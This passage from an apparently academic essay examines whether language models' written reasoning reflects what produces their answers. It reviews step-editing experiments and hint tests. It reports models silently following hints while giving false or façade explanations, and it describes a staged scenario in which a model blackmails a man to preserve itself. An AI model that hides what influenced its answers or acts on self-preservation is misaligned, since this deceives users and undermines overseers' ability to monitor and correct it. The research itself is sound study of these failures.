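Muhammad considers the objection that people also hedge, forget and contradict themselves, and replies that others can later remind them of what they said and hold them to it, while Claude is not bound in any robust sense by its earlier answers. The difficulty is greatest between conversations. A model that told one passenger 16:15 has no trace of that answer when the next passenger asks, unless someone supplies a record.

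However, commitments do not always depend on memory. As Muhammad notes, Brandom compares scorekeeping to common law, where earlier decisions guide later ones. A judge may have to follow a ruling that someone else wrote decades ago, because the ruling is on record and other courts will enforce it. Within a conversation, the transcript is a record, and the user can point to the bus and ask the model to reconcile it with 17:15. But the model has nothing like the other courts to enforce that record. *Asymmetric Communication* makes the related point that a model's output leads people to keep score, though the model keeps none itself.

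Developers could carry the record over by giving the model its earlier conversations. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) show a difficulty with this. They instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered a question correctly and then saw an argument for a wrong option. The models gave up between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their right answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven, and for Qwen3.5-4B it rose from 64.3 to 83.0 per cent. The statement was true but misleading, because the models had no record of being instructed to write the argument. A person could have replied that they wrote it only because somebody told them to. The models were influenced by words presented as their own, whether or not those words had ever expressed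 a commitment.

It is also unclear who the speaker is. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on formal logic and found that models often wrote proof steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. If the speaker is the model, it has incompatible commitments and ought to withdraw one of them. If each conversation creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might, two speakers have disagreed. Each could answer for its own claims while its conversation lasts, and forgetting them afterwards would be no more a failure to answer for them than a person's death is. But a person who keeps giving wrong arrival times loses the authority to be believed next time, and a speaker that exists for only one conversation has much less of that authority to lose.

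## Does the answer depend on what the reasoning says?

Researchers test whether the written steps helped produce a model's answer by changing the steps before the model answers and seeing whether the answer changes too. A model's response to a later challenge can't show what produced its original answer.

In the train example, an experimenter could change both mentions of "35" to "45". The experimenter would also have to delete the original "16:15" from the end of the working, or the model could copy it. The model would then continue from "95 minutes is 1 hour 45; 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40; plus 45 minutes is". A model that uses the steps should answer 16:25, while one that works from the question or from memory will still answer 16:15.

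Let Q be the question, R the original reasoning, R′ the altered reasoning and A the answer. The effect of the alteration on the probability of a particular answer *a* is

E(*a*) = P(A = *a* | Q, R) − P(A = *a* | Q, R′).

The question is the same in both terms, so any real difference must have come through the reasoning. Keeping R fixed and changing Q measures the question's direct effect on the answer.

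Suppose the experimenter runs each version 20 times and gets these results, which are invented:

| Answer | Original steps | Steps with "45" |
|---|---|---|
| 16:15 | 19 | 5 |
| 16:25 | 0 | 13 |
| Anything else | 1 | 2 |

The share of runs answering 16:15 fell from 19/20 to 5/20, an effect of 0.70. The share that followed the altered text was 13/20, or 65 per cent, because one of the 14 runs that abandoned 16:15 gave some other answer. The second figure better measures whether the answer depends on what the reasoning says, since a change that merely confuses the model will also make it abandon its answer. With only 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is about 43 to 82 per cent.

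A step is load-bearing if removing or altering it changes the answer. In this invented case, the "35" is load-bearing in most runs but not all.

### The first experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In "early answering", they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In "adding mistakes", a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the first model continued from there.

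In one question, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. When the 24 in the model's reasoning was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67 per cent, although 7.2 is slightly closer to 6.

The model depended on its reasoning far more for some questions than for others. The reasoning changed its answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, where the model could already answer 82 to 96 per cent without any reasoning. The model's answers depended on reasoning more for a civil service logic exam than for any other set except algebra, yet reasoning raised accuracy on that exam only from 42 to 43 per cent. Presumably it changed nearly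 as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The other two alterations tested whether something besides the meaning of the text was helping. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the exact wording probably didn't encode hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with dots removed the benefit, which suggested that having more tokens to compute over wasn't enough to help.

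The result with dots no longer holds for all models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and made it answer without written reasoning. It solved 31 per cent of them, but 61 per cent when filler such as dots or a counting sequence came between the question and the answer. Filler contains no reasons, so an improvement when a model writes more doesn't by itself show that the content helped. To test that, experimenters have to vary the content.

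In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered both the reasoning and the instructions to sort tasks into four causal structures. In a chain, the instructions affect the reasoning, and only the reasoning affects the answer. With a common cause, the instructions affect both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. In a full connection, the instructions and the reasoning both affect the answer. In the fourth structure, isolation, neither affects the answer.

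How OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached its answers depended on the task. On school word problems, its accuracy was 74 per cent with its own reasoning, 100 per cent when given correct reasoning, and 2 per cent when given reasoning with random numbers. Rewording the instructions or suggesting a wrong answer made no significant difference, so Bao and colleagues classified this as a chain, in which the instructions lead to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. When the model added numbers of six or nine digits, neither correct nor corrupted working had a significant effect, but suggesting a wrong answer cut its accuracy from 78 to 23 per cent, although the written working stayed the same. This is a common cause structure, in which the instructions lead to the working and the answer separately, so the model wrote out column addition but got its answer some other way.

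The word "chain" is slightly too strong. Bao and colleagues varied the wording around each problem but not the problem itself, so GPT-3.5 could still have been taking some figures directly from the problem. To test this in the train example, one would have to change "14:40" to "14:50" in the question and leave the steps alone. If the model still answered 16:15, the question would be affecting the answer only through the steps.

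### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning and gave the model the question with the remaining sentences. The model's step necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changed its answer. They also gave the model the question with only one sentence of the reasoning. The model's step sufficiency is the share of sentences that were enough on their own to bring back the original answer. The table shows five of the models on two tasks, judging whether a review is positive and solving school word problems.

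| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Most general-purpose models had a necessity below 18 per cent on both tasks, though MiniMax-M2.5 reached 37 per cent on reviews. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity between 74 and 88 per cent on five of the six tasks, but 24 per cent on medical questions. OpenAI and DeepSeek both trained their reasoning models with rewards, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that this kind of training makes individual steps matter.

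The results for o4-mini are hard to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. A sufficiency of 1.6 per cent means either that o4-mini reversed its verdict on almost every review or that the program reading its replies often failed to find a verdict. Reordering the sentences also changed its answer 91 per cent of the time, although order hardly matters in a list of a film's faults. If the program counted unreadable replies as changed answers, it would have inflated the necessity score too. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar fault in the program that read Claude's answers about news topics. When they corrected it, Claude's necessity score fell from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

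The low scores also need careful interpretation. The model could see the question throughout, and it doesn't need any reasoning to tell that a reviewer who calls a film "very, very slow" disliked it. Deleting one sentence may also leave the answer in another. In the train example, deleting "14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40" leaves "plus 35 minutes is 16:15", and the model can copy the answer from there. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 per cent of the mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. Its answers clearly depended on the reasoning as a whole, even though deleting any one sentence almost never changed them.

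When a model has two routes to an answer and each is enough on its own, removing them one at a time won't show that either matters. For example, a model might remember 16:15 from a timetable and also get it by adding up the times correctly. If an experimenter removes either route, the other still gives 16:15.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out, but their argument reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, deleting a step disrupts at most one in *k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 routes to a verdict on a film review, which would be absurd. But their bound implies that *k* is at most 1 divided by the necessity, so GPT-5.4 has at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

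### Checks that change nothing

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer and then keep writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence, made them answer, and recorded how probable the answer was. They used only problems on which the reasoning had improved the result. The probability usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens for Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work after the jump, but the answer stayed the same.

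Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that the process produces them but they don't affect its outcome. To test this, they changed numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent, so the later text did have some effect on the answer.

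A check may also change nothing because the earlier work was right. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total leaves it as it was, but the second sum was still worth doing if a different result would have made them correct the first. To judge a model's check, we need to know whether it would have changed the answer if the earlier work had been wrong.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, devised a score that covers this case. Let *y* be the model's final answer, C the steps before the one under test, and *s* that step. C′ and *s*′ are the same texts with small changes to their numbers. The score is

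T(*s*) = ½ ( |P(*y* | C, *s*) − P(*y* | C, *s*′)| + |P(*y* | C′, *s*) − P(*y* | C′, *s*′)| ).

The first difference shows how much the step matters when the earlier steps are intact. The second shows how much it matters when they are damaged. Suppose that after the usual working, the model writes "Check: 15:40 plus 20 minutes is 16:00, plus 15 is 16:15". With the working intact, spoiling the check might make no difference. With the working damaged, a correct check might raise the probability of 16:15 from 0.2 to 0.9. The score would then be ½(0 + 0.7), or 0.35, while a test that left the earlier steps intact would have given zero. (These figures are invented.)

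Zhao and colleagues call a reasoning step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, which has over a trillion weights, and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one case, after the earlier numbers were corrupted, the model wrote down the wrong answer even though a correct check came immediately before it.

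The score may make too many steps look decorative, because Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after each one. A first step that the model will need ten lines later can score close to zero, since the model can't yet find the answer with or without it. But when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps all at once, its accuracy barely fell, so many of those steps were dispensable.

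### Easy problems and hard ones

The 2023 results on school science questions suggested that a model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning when the model can answer without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this directly, using questions that the small model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Jia and Mu altered one step of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

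| | Model's usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The exam questions all had the same format, but the altered step misled the model on 7.5 per cent of the high-school psychology questions and 53.7 per cent of the global facts questions.

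The comparison could not separate difficulty from the type of alteration, because Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the word problems and statements in the other two sets. They therefore ran the missing combinations. Altered statements misled the model on 6.5 per cent of the word problems, while altered numbers misled it on 64.5 per cent of the multistep arithmetic problems, which belong to the hardest set. They attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of alteration. The type probably matters more than that, because altered statements misled the model on at most 24.2 per cent of the multistep arithmetic problems, well under half the rate for altered numbers.

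Still, difficulty matters a great deal. A model that can easily work out the answer from the question alone can still get it right when the written reasoning contains an error. On a hard problem, the text may be the only place where the intermediate results exist. Cox and colleagues' small models fit this pattern, since their answers were largely settled in advance except on logic problems. A given model may therefore use its reasoning for one question and not for the next.

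Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, show how much the other route matters. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from what the model has written, so every edit implies exactly one new answer, as in the train example. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth some number of points, then gives a total. In another, it writes down the value of every variable as a short program runs, then states the program's output.

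Qwen3 32B's total matched its list in 85 per cent of cases, and in 75 per cent its totals matched both the original list and the edited one. With programs, the figures were 66 and 24 per cent. A grader can hardly reach the total except through the list, but with programs the model still had the program and its input after the edit and could work out the output again from those. Some of the failures were also simply arithmetic errors. When Somov and colleagues let the models pass what they had written to an outside program that applied the rule, most of the gap disappeared.

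### Reasoning that a different model wrote

Written steps that help only the model that wrote them might be working as a private prompt rather than through their meaning. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning from three stronger models to four weaker ones, the receivers. On problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, the stronger Qwen3-4B scored 70 per cent by itself and the weakest receiver scored 16 per cent. When given a stronger model's complete reasoning, the receivers came within 0.17 percentage points of that model's score on average.

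Much of this was copying, since complete reasoning usually states the answer. To find out how much, Cheng and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and gave the receivers one part, then two, and so on. When the receivers had to answer at once, 94.5 per cent of their first successes came after the text had stated the answer, but when they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1 per cent came before that point.

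The second figure is somewhat inflated because it includes problems that the receivers could have solved without help, and the best of them could solve 46 per cent. But partial reasoning also raised their accuracy, even though it didn't yet contain an answer to copy. A receiver that completes another model's unfinished derivation is using the derivation's content, at least in the sense that its next steps build on the results so far.

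This is evidence against the suggestion by Floridi and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning helps by triggering a style of writing associated with correct solutions. The receivers could already write in that style, yet they did better when the steps contained progress on the problem. The result is less informative about the model that wrote the steps, since a student who copies a proof without following it may still give a classmate everything she needs to understand the theorem.

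### What a planted error does

The edited working in the train example wrongly converts 95 minutes to 1 hour 45, while the question still gives 95 minutes. A model that read this carefully would correct the mistake and answer 16:15. The experimenter would then record that the model had failed to follow the text, even though it had read the text and corrected it.

Jia and Mu tried to distinguish models that corrected an altered step from models that ignored it. They asked another model to sort the cases in which the alteration had not led to a wrong answer. It classified between 4 and 89 per cent of them as ignoring the step, depending on how its instructions were worded. Two people who sorted 500 cases by hand agreed almost completely, and they often judged that a step had been ignored in cases that the sorting model had classified as corrections. The rate at which models follow a planted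 error is therefore fairly secure, but it's much less clear what happened in the remaining cases. The difference matters for whether a model has reasons, because only a model that corrects the step, for example by rejecting "1 hour 45" because 95 minutes is 1 hour 35, is doing what a good reasoner does.

A better edit would change a fact that the question doesn't give. Suppose the user gives only the train's name and its departure time, 14:40, and the model writes "this train takes 95 minutes" before working out the arrival time. If we change 95 to 105, the model can't tell that the number is wrong unless it remembers the timetable. If it then answers 16:25, it has followed the edited text without missing an error it could have caught.

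Even a harmless edit can be text that the model would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much this matters in a staged scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other reasoning had almost no effect. They then had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and kept one with the meaning they wanted. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. So a model that doesn't respond to an experimenter's edit might still have responded to the same thought in its own words.

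Deleting a sentence has a drawback too, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the rest of the reasoning until the idea no longer appeared. When they did this with sentences in which a model put its own survival first, it took only one to four attempts to remove them, and the model was about as likely to blackmail the man as before. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A reader of the original reasoning would have taken self-preservation for the motive, but writing it down had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. The concern itself might still have played a part, since a model could respond to the threat in the scenario without writing about it.

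### What dependence proves

When editing the reasoning changes the answer to the one the new text supports, the content of the reasoning made a difference to the answer, as both the simple causal theory and Lewis's point about probability require. There is good evidence that this happens on hard problems. Defenders of the by-product view can accept this, but they can't then say that the steps merely accompany an answer the model would have given anyway.

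Failing to find that the answer depends on the stated reasoning proves less than finding that it does, because the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. If so, the stated steps could still be among the answer's grounds on Swain's theory.

An answer can also depend on the reasoning through a deviant causal chain, in which the reasoning causes the answer but not in the way that would make it the answer's grounds. In the simplest case, the model just copies a conclusion stated in the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a model that writes reasoning before it decides how to navigate. When the experimenters gave it different reasoning, its navigation score fell from 72 to 12, but it might only have copied the words "turn right". A second test, intended to rule this out, produced a fall of about the same size. The objection is weaker when the text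 leads to a conclusion without stating it, as "15:40 plus 45 minutes" leads to 16:25.

Memorised links are harder to rule out. The model that memorised "16:15" after "35" might also have memorised "16:25" after "45", from a slower train in the same timetable. It would then pass the test at the beginning of this section without doing any addition. An experimenter can detect this by testing many departure times and journey lengths, since no timetable contains them all. A model that adds correctly, but only to please whoever wrote the figures, would also pass those tests.

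Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, offer a more exact way to describe what remains. They first identify the earlier steps that are just enough to justify the answer. Call these S, and call all the other steps U. The answer's total dependence on the reasoning then splits in two:

I(A; S, U | Q) = I(A; S | Q) + I(A; U | Q, S).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the train example, S consists of "15:40" and "plus 35 minutes". Suppose the reasoning also mentions that the user hopes to arrive by 16:15. If that remark makes the answer "16:15" more likely, its influence belongs to the last term, which Liu and colleagues count as unfaithful. The last term tended to be larger when there was more uncertainty about the answer, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was right.

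This detects influences that come from the wrong part of the text. It doesn't detect the memorised "35", because that influence comes from a step that supports the answer and is therefore included in the first term, along with genuine addition. Editing text may also exaggerate how much a model relies on a step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reports that, on the same problems, editing the words produced the predicted new answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, while replacing the activations behind them produced it in 76.9 per cent.

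## What does it show when a model leaves out an influence?

Editing a model's written steps can show whether they affect its answer, but it can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote about. Researchers study such influences with hint tests, in which they ask a model the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the cue, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

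Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, and it normally answers 16:15. An experimenter adds a note saying that a teacher thinks the answer is 16:05, and the model switches to 16:05. It writes "95 minutes is 1 hour 25; 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40; plus 25 minutes is 16:05" and doesn't mention the note. A reader would attribute the error to a slip in converting minutes to hours and would have no reason to suspect the teacher's opinion.

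Researchers usually summarise such tests as a disclosure rate. They take the cases in which the hint changed the answer to the suggested one, and calculate the percentage in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 100 of 500 answers and the model mentions it in 30 of those 100, the disclosure rate is 30 per cent, not 6 per cent. The other 400 cases don't count, because the hint had no effect to disclose.

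It is hard to count exactly how many answers the hint changed, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A few of the switches would have happened without the hint, and counting them makes the disclosure rate look lower than it is.

### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team arranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations defended the wrong options in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

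In the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's opinion, a symbol marking the desired answers, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The news article *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that another model judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. The disclosure rate was 25 per cent for Claude and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

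Training can make a model use hints more without making it mention them more. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75 per cent of the time, so the model could score about 75 per cent by copying them. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often but still seldom mentioned them. The reward depended on the answer, and mentioning the hint did not improve the answer.

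Later models have often disclosed more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions and versions of Chen's six hints to 12 models with publicly available weights. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the difference.

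A higher disclosure rate does not mean that a model is silently swayed less often. Leaving out the hint that only rearranged the options, each model answered 2,490 questions with hints. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the suggested answer 1,308 times and disclosed the hint in 68.3 per cent of those cases, which leaves about 415 silent switches. Seed-1.6-Flash switched only 612 times, so its much lower disclosure rate leaves about 369. Someone who wants to know how often a hidden influence changes an answer needs the product

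P(silent switch) = P(switch) × (1 − disclosure rate).

This comes to about 17 per cent for Qwen and 15 per cent for Seed.

### The reasoning and the reply

Many models write their reasoning separately from the reply the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested, and searched both texts for words associated with that hint.

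| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of the 819 replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words that the search treated as references to a hint, although 93 per cent of its reasoning traces did. The search probably overstates the gap, because the words included "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which a model may well use in a science problem without referring to any hint. The reasoning is also much longer than the reply, so it is more likely to contain one of the words by chance.

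In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their replies. But a reply may leave out the hint simply because it is short. A model that replies only "16:05" has given the user no reasons, true or false. The reply is a pretext if the model writes in its reasoning that it will go along with the teacher, then tells the user "16:05, because 95 minutes is 1 hour 25". Counting replies that lack certain words doesn't distinguish the two cases.

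Hints can also reach a model in less obvious ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with cues about a user's preferences, such as political views. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as an email, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to fit its answer to the preference.

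All 15 models disclosed a cue's influence less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling models to say where their information came from narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models. But for four of those seven, this was mainly because they more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so.

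### How the scorer changes the result

Deciding whether a piece of reasoning discloses a hint is often difficult. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied different scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases from the 12-model study. One method searched for telltale phrases and passed any case without them to a panel of three models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

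| Hint | Cases | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Young reports an overall figure of 74.4 per cent for phrase search alone, but combining the separate figures for the five hints gives about 82 per cent. Phrase search may therefore be closer to the panel method than the reported overall figure suggests.

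For expert opinions, the panel method and Sonnet agreed on 56.5 per cent of cases. Two scorers choosing at random, but with the same overall rates, would have agreed on 53.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

The choice of scorer also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent by the panel method and 74.8 per cent by Sonnet. It scored 39 per cent in Chen's study and 59 per cent in another 2025 study, which Barez and colleagues cite. The studies used different hints and perhaps different versions of the model, so their figures are not directly comparable.

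Much of the disagreement between scorers is over passages like this one from Young, where a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, "I also arrive at B". The phrase search counts this as disclosure because it mentions the professor. Sonnet does not, because the model presents its analysis as independent. If the professor's opinion did change the answer, the passage is more misleading than silence would have been, because it implies that the model would have chosen B anyway. So a model can mention a hint and still give a false account of its reasons.

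### Is an omission a false explanation?

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical influence, and the reasoning must meet the proper standards, such as those of logic. Hint tests mainly measure the third condition, which Barez and colleagues call "completeness". They say the requirement of good logic is not strict, since a model may itself reason badly. That seems right, because a faithful record of bad reasoning should include the mistakes.

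They conclude that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. This conclusion is narrower than their title suggests, and they still recommend using written reasoning for communication and for monitoring models. They are worried because many researchers skip the checks. In their sample of 1,000 papers on written reasoning, 21.7 per cent relied on it as an account of what a model was actually doing.

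In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation runs along many routes at once, so any readable account of it must omit some of them. An explanation can therefore be correct about some of what produced an answer without naming every influence.

People can leave out a cause of their answer without misstating their grounds for it. So-Hyun would not have identified the dog's breed without Adede's remark, but she would be right not to give the remark as her reason. In a hint test, her omission would still count as a failure to disclose an influence.

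Barez and colleagues reply that models should meet a higher standard than people. We can often check what people say against other evidence, such as documents. Training can also teach a model to keep an objective out of its reasoning, and researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be wrong with a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to want complete explanations from models, but they don't show that an incomplete explanation gives false reasons.

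Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if given more chances. They generated 128 pieces of reasoning for each question and kept the *n* that ended in the suggested answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* chosen at random mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For one small model and a professor's hint, this probability was close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. For hints hidden in metadata or in the marking of examples, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

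This is weak evidence that the attempts that don't mention the hint were merely incomplete. A model that mentions the hint in only 10 per cent of independent attempts has an 81 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with more attempts is evidence against chance, but the probability of at least one mention can never fall as the number of attempts grows. Their comparison between hints is more informative, because it suggests that models are more likely to mention an expert than a tag in the question's metadata.

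METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether reasoning could be informative even when it was incomplete (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). It took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added clues to the answer. Because of those earlier failures, a correct answer was good evidence that the model had used the clue. The clues ranged from the answer itself to puzzles that the model could solve only by writing out steps.

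In 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue. To get enough runs that used the clues, METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt that pushed models to follow them, which may also have made the models more open about doing so.

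METR's looser standard accepts reasoning that shows every major step, even if it misstates where those steps came from. In one invented example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then works out 23. This reasoning is useful to someone monitoring the model because it reveals that something other than the original problem is guiding the answer. But it is still a false account of the model's grounds, since the multiplication came from the clue.

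### Moving the reasoning to a question without the hint

If the stated steps would not have led to the answer without the note, leaving the note out makes them a façade, in Anscombe's sense of stated reasons that hide the real ones. Suppose the model had written "95 minutes is 1 hour 35; 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40; plus 35 minutes is 16:05". These steps lead to 16:15, so something else must have produced 16:05. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model correctly works out that a triangle has sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, then copies a false total of 32 from the prompt without saying so.

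The version with "1 hour 25" is different. The note may have made the model more likely to convert the minutes wrongly, but the wrong conversion does lead to 16:05. An experimenter can separate the two cases by keeping the steps, deleting the note and the final "16:05", and letting the model finish. The quantity that matters is

F = P(16:05 | note, steps) − P(16:05 | no note, same steps).

With "1 hour 25", the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, so F is 0.05 and the steps can lead to the answer without the note. With "1 hour 35", they might be 0.95 and 0.02. F is then 0.93, and the stated steps are a façade. (These figures are invented.)

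Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which a professor's hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose reasoning that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its opening sentences to the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. A post on this work, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, reports that the more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the suggested answer.

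The post interprets this as biased reasoning, which it argues is often not just a justification for an answer already chosen. With a hint, the chance that the model writes a sentence favouring one answer might rise from 5 to 10 per cent, and many small effects like this add up. Reasoning that never mentions a bias can still be different because of it, so a forum critique, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, is too quick to describe Turpin's design as roughly holding the reasoning constant while the bias varies.

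Selection could produce the same pattern, because Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that ended in the suggested answer. Such reasoning would probably favour that answer even if the model had written it without a hint. But in the post, the sentences that did most to favour the suggested answer also tended to be the ones that the hint had made more likely, which is some evidence against this explanation. Copying could also explain part of the effect, since later sentences may already state the answer.

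Zaman and Srivastava separated the routes in a similar way. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with a hint and the reasoning written for that. If *p* is the probability of the suggested answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect comes from changing the reasoning while leaving the hint out. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through the stated reasoning. When metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which is closer to what we would expect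 if the stated reasoning were a façade.

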